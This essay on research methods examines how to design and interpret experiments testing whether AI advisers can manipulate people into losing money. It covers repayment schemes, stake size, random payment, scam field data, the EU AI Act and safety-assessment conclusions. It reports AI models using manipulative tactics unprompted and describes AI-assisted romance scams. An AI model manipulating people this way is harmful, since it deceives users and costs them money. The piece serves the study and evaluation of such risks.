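Participants should not lose money by withdrawing. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), researchers showed people random predictions of their behaviour and told them the truth at the end. Participants could then withdraw, but had to acknowledge that they might lose any bonus they had earned. In a study of financial loss, a rule like this would charge people for objecting to being misled. A researcher can avoid this by paying the refund before asking whether participants want to withdraw their data.

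But letting participants withdraw their data can bias the results. Suppose 300 of 500 participants lose money, a rate of 60%. If 30 of the losers withdraw their data and nobody else does, the rate falls only to 57%. If half of the losers withdraw, it falls to 43%, and the AI system looks much less dangerous than it is.

### A repayment scheme for 500 people

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives each of 500 participants $10, and an AI adviser tries to steer them into a fund that loses $6 of it. The adviser succeeds with 300 of them, and the other 200 resist. The table compares four ways of paying the participants, excluding the basic fee for taking part.

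| Scheme | Each person who lost $6 leaves with | Each person who resisted leaves with | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repayment | $4 | $10 | $3,200 |
| Repay the losses | $10 | $10 | $5,000 |
| Repay the losses and pay everyone $1 for the debriefing | $11 | $11 | $5,500 |
| Pay everyone an extra $6 | $10 | $16 | $6,200 |

Repaying the losses costs $1,800. Even if all 500 people had lost $6, the total paid to participants, including repayments, would still be $5,000, the sum of their original endowments. Cost is therefore a weak excuse not to repay them. If 25 participants close the browser early and 15 of them have lost money, the researcher still owes those 15 a total of $90 and should send it without waiting for them to ask.

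Some of the 300 would have chosen the bad fund without any advice. If the rate among unadvised participants is 20%, the adviser caused about 200 of the 300 losses, but the researcher can't tell which ones. Repaying two-thirds of each loss would cost $1,200, which equals the total loss the adviser caused. But it would leave everyone the adviser misled $2 short, and repaying everyone in full would cost only $600 more.

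Deciding what to repay is harder when participants start with nothing and can earn a bonus. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a human or OpenAI's o3 model tried to influence people who could earn $1 each time they made the best choice. Their average bonus was 9 cents. Paying them the maximum would also compensate some people for bad choices they would have made without any persuasion.

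Repaying only the participants who lost money takes nothing from those who resisted the manipulation, since they still receive the $10 they expected. But they could complain that the researcher told them a careful choice would leave them $6 better off than a careless one, then erased the difference. They also sat through the same manipulation and received nothing for it. Paying everyone $1 for the debriefing partly addresses this complaint. It is a reasonable rate for five minutes' work, and it pays people for their time rather than for having been deceived.

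Giving everyone an extra $6 preserves the reward for resisting and still leaves those who lost money with $10. It is also the only repayment in the table that the researcher could announce beforehand without weakening the incentive, because participants would receive the $6 whatever they chose and a bad choice would still cost them $6. But announcing the payment would amount to raising the endowment from $10 to $16.

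## What do small stakes leave untested?

A $10 endowment is small enough to repay easily. In the AI manipulation experiments that used real money, participants could lose a few dollars of guaranteed pay or miss out on a modest prize. Victims of romance-baiting scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Results from such small sums might not apply to fraud, for three reasons. People might be harder to manipulate when they have more to lose. An AI system might have more influence, or less, over several weeks than in one short conversation. And the people most likely to lose their savings might never enter the study. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. For example, a study that offered everyone $1,000 would still not measure the effect of a month of daily messages.

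### Does more money make people more careful?

The best evidence on stakes comes from experiments without AI. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, which made the risky lottery more attractive. Someone who cared only about the average payment would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one. They also multiplied all the payments by 20, 50 or 90, using both imaginary money and real cash.

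| Payments multiplied by | Safe lottery pays | Risky lottery pays | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, imaginary money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.60 or $2 | $0.10 or $3.85 | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 | $32 or $40 | $2 or $77 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | $80 or $100 | $5 or $192.50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | $144 or $180 | $9 or $346.50 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People typically switched to the risky lottery when the chance of the higher payment reached about 60% at the lowest stakes and about 80% at the highest. Only 18 people faced the highest stakes, and all of them had already made the low-stakes and imaginary choices, which could have influenced their later ones. In a 2005 paper with the same main title, Holt and Laury removed this problem by giving each of 168 new participants only one version of the task. Multiplying real payments by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from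 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying imaginary ones barely changed it (5.6 to 5.7).

If people treat financial advice the same way, experiments with a dollar or two overstate how easily an AI adviser could talk them into gambling their savings. But a dishonest adviser can also appeal to caution. Somebody who grows more cautious as the sums increase may be more attracted to a fund the adviser falsely calls guaranteed, or quicker to move money out of an account supposedly under attack. Small stakes could lead experiments to understate how well this kind of manipulation works.

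Larger sums can also change how much people care about things other than money. In the ultimatum game, a responder can punish an unfair offer only by giving up their own share. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) found that responders in Indian villages were less likely to reject the same percentage offer when the stakes were high. The experiment varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000 and used a design that encouraged low offers. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was worth about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was worth about a year's. With so few offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could be as high as about 20%.

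*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1995) found no such change in Indonesia, where the stakes reached three times participants' monthly spending. Perhaps people give up their pride only for exceptional amounts. The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies because earlier results conflicted and many experiments had been too small to detect an effect.

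Politeness and curiosity, like pride, can sway participants in an AI experiment when little money is at stake. A participant might give up 50 cents to humour a chatbot but would be unlikely to give up a year's income for that reason, so small stakes could exaggerate the AI's influence. They could also hide some of it, because somebody who ignores a pushy adviser on principle when $6 is at stake may find it much harder to turn down a promised fortune.

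*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason better when more money is at stake, which the lotteries and ultimatum games did not. It gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that most people get wrong. One concerns a disease that affects 1% of women and a test that detects 80% of cases but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the disease, but people usually guess far too high. The maximum bonus for correct answers was either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical student's monthly income.

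Students offered $130 spent about 40% longer on the problems than students offered $1.30 but did little better. In five of the six tasks, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly, and error rates across the tasks still ranged from 40% to 90%. Only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test improved, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 experimental economists and students for predictions, and the average prediction was that the larger bonus would improve performance by 25%.

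So if an AI adviser misleads someone with a statistic, a larger sum at stake may make that person think longer without helping them spot the mistake. In that case, small-stakes experiments would give roughly the right answer. But the students had nobody to consult. A person deciding about their savings can use the extra time to phone a relative, which might protect them, or to keep talking to the adviser, which probably won't.

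No AI system tried to persuade anyone in these experiments, and research on people working with AI systems has barely addressed the question. In a review of papers up to November 2023, Kaur and colleagues found that 52 of the 97 papers mentioned a bonus and only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. Most of the bonuses they quote are a few cents or a few dollars. One scheme paid 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one.

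A few of the papers deliberately varied the payments. In one, rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI system. In another, the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model within the limited range tested. These were studies of ordinary AI assistance, so they don't show whether people resist a manipulative system more when a mistake costs them more money.

### Weeks instead of minutes

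In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the AI system, whereas romance-baiting scams last weeks or months. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers, citing privacy, encourage victims to move to an encrypted app, which begins to isolate them and avoids the safeguards on social media.

More time doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Over several weeks, a victim may grow attached, but may also notice a contradiction or mention the new friend to somebody sceptical. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants complied less with the AI system's false arguments as the questions went on. However, a quiz gives people little chance to form a friendship, and the week-long experiment that did allow for one involved 22 people and no money.

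The money at stake in a scam also grows over time. A $10 experiment may imitate the small first investment well, but not the larger ones that follow. When victims try to withdraw their money, scammers invent fees, account freezes or system errors, and victims must choose between paying more and abandoning what they have already paid. A single choice between two funds can't reproduce that pressure.

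A researcher could study the effect of longer contact with an adviser without raising the stakes. Some participants might talk to the adviser for a month before making a decision worth $10, while others talk to it only once. The financial risk would be small, but participants who had come to value the relationship might be distressed when the researcher ended it.

### The people who never enter the study

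Scammers choose their victims, so an average across the general public is a poor guide to who loses money. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that scam workers had to find out each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and that the workers' team then decided whether to continue. Scammers look for people who have money and seem open to manipulation, for example because they are lonely.

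Ethical screening removes only some of the likely victims missing from these studies. Excluding participants with large debts makes little difference to what a study can show about romance-baiting, because scammers drop targets who can't pay. Excluding people in emotional distress probably matters more. Other likely victims don't sign up in the first place. A person with $200,000 in savings is unlikely to spend half an hour on an online quiz for £5, and if they did, a $10 endowment would mean less to them than to most participants.

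Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future research could examine highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people, and settings such as companionship and romance. Large losses would also be hardest to justify in those settings.

### Paying a few people a lot

The obvious way to raise the stakes is to give participants more money to lose. Giving $1,000 to each of the 10,101 people in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments would cost about $10.1 million. If the researchers instead carried out the decisions of one participant in every 100, chosen at random, the bill would fall to about $101,000. The expected stake would also fall, to $10 per person. With *N* participants, a chance *p* of selection and an endowment *A*, the expected cost before any losses is

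*N* × *p* × *A*,

and each person's expected endowment is *p* × *A*. A 1% chance of $1,000 therefore costs the researcher as much as a certain $10.

Paying only a few randomly selected participants needn't change which fund each participant prefers. Their choice matters only if they are selected, in which case the whole $1,000 is at stake, so they should choose as if they had been. But the low odds give them less reason to check what the adviser says. Suppose checking takes ten minutes, which the participant values at $2, and reduces the chance of losing $600 by ten percentage points. Checking is worth $60 if they are certain to be paid but only 60 cents if they have a 1% chance, so a sensible person wouldn't check. Random payment could therefore make people look easier to manipulate than they would be if they were certain to receive the money.

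*Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* examines random payment using Holt and Laury's lotteries at 50 times the original sums, in euros. People reliably choose the safe lottery more often when real stakes rise, so their choices indicate how strong the incentive is. A researcher could add the same lotteries to an AI manipulation experiment. If participants with a 1% chance of payment chose as people do when playing for a few dollars, the promised $1,000 would not be working as a large stake.

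The researcher could also select the winners before the conversation. For the same $101,000, 101 people could each receive $1,000, and about half could talk to the adviser. Everyone would face the full stake, but the study would detect only large differences. Suppose the adviser raises the share of people who choose the worse fund by 40 percentage points at small stakes. With about 50 people in each group, the researcher would have a good chance of noticing a change only if the higher stakes cut that effect to about 15 points. Participants would still be risking a windfall, and $1,000 for an afternoon might tempt some to join against their better judgement.

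### Where the same sum is worth more

Enke and colleagues could afford high stakes because they worked in Kenya. They estimated that a $130 bonus there had the purchasing power of about $2,350 in the United States. They chose a laboratory that never deceives participants, so that students would believe they would really be paid.

This approach raises a problem of fairness. The blog summary of Andersen and colleagues' experiment questions the ethics of offering poor villagers a month's or a year's income when some will probably lose it after a nudge towards unfair offers. An AI manipulation experiment would go further, because the researcher would set out to talk people out of the money. Poorer people would bear the risk, while the findings might mainly help companies and regulators in rich countries. The research would be easier to justify if it studied frauds that target people in the participants'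 own country, who also need protection.

The results might not apply in other countries either. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to give up money in the health and public policy experiments, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing beliefs less often. The ₹180 bonus probably bought more in India than $3 did in the United States, so if people just guarded more valuable sums more carefully, Indian participants should have given up money less often. The countries differ in too many other ways for this to be a test of stakes, but it is a reason not to assume that a month's income has the same effect everywhere.

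### Can large gains replace losses?

The high-stakes experiments by Holt and Laury, Andersen and colleagues, and Enke and colleagues all offered people the chance to win money. An ethics board is more likely to accept this kind of offer than a large loss, and Maier and colleagues also offered a £97 lottery prize. A manipulative adviser could try to talk participants out of part of a $1,000 prize, which would show whether they check its claims more carefully when a mistake is expensive.

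Large gains are a reasonable way to study carefulness but don't work well for studying desperation, because missing a prize doesn't leave anyone unable to pay the rent. It also doesn't put participants in the position of a victim who has lost half their savings and is told that one more payment will recover the money. Kaur and colleagues note that penalties might increase motivation because of loss aversion, but warn that heavy ones could discourage people from taking part and raise ethical concerns.

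### Learning from losses that have already happened

Researchers can also study losses they did not cause. These cases include sums and relationships that no ethics board would allow in an experiment, but the AI system's contribution to the loss is hard to isolate.

Interviews with victims can show how a fraud unfolded. Besides scam insiders, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims found through a Chinese support group. People who ignored the first message have no reason to join such a group, so victims' accounts can't show which tactics led some people to pay when others didn't. Victims also may not know whether a person or an AI system wrote the messages. Insiders often know, but they can't tell whether a particular victim would have paid a human scammer anyway.

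Fraud reports cover many more people but miss victims who are too ashamed to report it or haven't yet realised they were cheated. If reported losses rose after a new chatbot appeared, the cause might be the chatbot, an increase in the number of scammers, or a greater willingness among victims to report.

Transaction records are better evidence of the amounts. Gressel and colleagues cite a figure of more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency laundered through scam-linked accounts in four years. Such records indicate the scale of the problem, but they don't include the conversations that led to the payments.

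AI companies have records of many conversations but usually can't see what users did with their money. Even if users let a company link their conversations to their financial records, people who ask a chatbot about a risky fund may already have been planning to buy it. A company could make a better comparison by giving a new model to randomly chosen users a month before everyone else. If those users lost more money than the others during that month, the new model would be the likely cause. Releasing a model that the company expected to be more manipulative would bring back the original ethical problem, so this method suits updates that the company has other reasons to make.

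Researchers could also randomly assign people to receive protection instead of manipulation. A bank might show a random half of its customers a warning about AI-generated investment advice before they transfer a large sum to a new recipient. If those customers lost less to fraud, the bank would have good evidence that the warning prevented real losses. The experiment would be fair only if nobody yet knew whether the warning worked, because a bank that knew it worked should show it to everyone. The experiment would measure the value of the warning, but not how much an AI system adds to an ordinary scam.

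### The European threshold

The EU AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which, according to the Act's preamble, includes sufficiently serious effects on people's financial interests. The Act sets no minimum sum, but losing 50 cents of a bonus would probably not qualify, and Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept any harm below the level the Act requires. They note that the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

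An experiment that follows this approach can't show that an AI system has caused significant harm, but it can contribute to an argument that such harm is likely. A regulator could combine experimental evidence that the system changes people's decisions with records of how much real victims lose. The argument would still depend on the assumption that people who follow an AI system's advice about $1 would also follow it about $10,000. The experiments on stake size give reasons to doubt that assumption, but don't show the size or even the direction of the error.

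Counting manipulative tactics can't replace an estimate of financial harm. In the public policy experiment, the model used such tactics in 8.8% of its responses without instructions to do so, and in 30.3% with them. The additional tactics did not make participants significantly more likely to change their beliefs or give up money. Across conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Akbulut and colleagues still argue, with good reason, for measuring tactics before a model's release, because an attempt to manipulate someone can wrong them even if it fails.

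### What a safety assessment can conclude

A positive result at small stakes is good evidence that an AI system can change decisions, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. If an AI adviser leads an extra 40 people in every 100 to choose a clearly worse fund, its developer has a strong reason to investigate before release, but can't conclude that 40% of users would hand over their savings.

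Small stakes are more useful for comparing models. If an updated model moves only 20 extra people in every 100 under identical conditions, it is probably safer with larger sums too. The ranking could still reverse if the two models use different tactics. False urgency might stop working once people have enough at stake to check whether the deadline is real, while a false guarantee might become more attractive.

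A null result supports a much weaker conclusion than a positive one. Suppose an AI system tries to talk 500 participants into giving up $6 and none do. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 people per million. A scammer who takes $50,000 from each victim can make a fortune at a far lower rate. The 0.6% limit also applies only to people like the participants, in conversations of the same length, with $6 at stake.

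The developer should therefore report the result together with the largest possible loss, the length of contact and the groups excluded. It could fairly claim that the system persuaded none of 500 adults without serious debts to give up $6 in a ten-minute conversation, but that result would not show that the system cannot talk people out of their savings.
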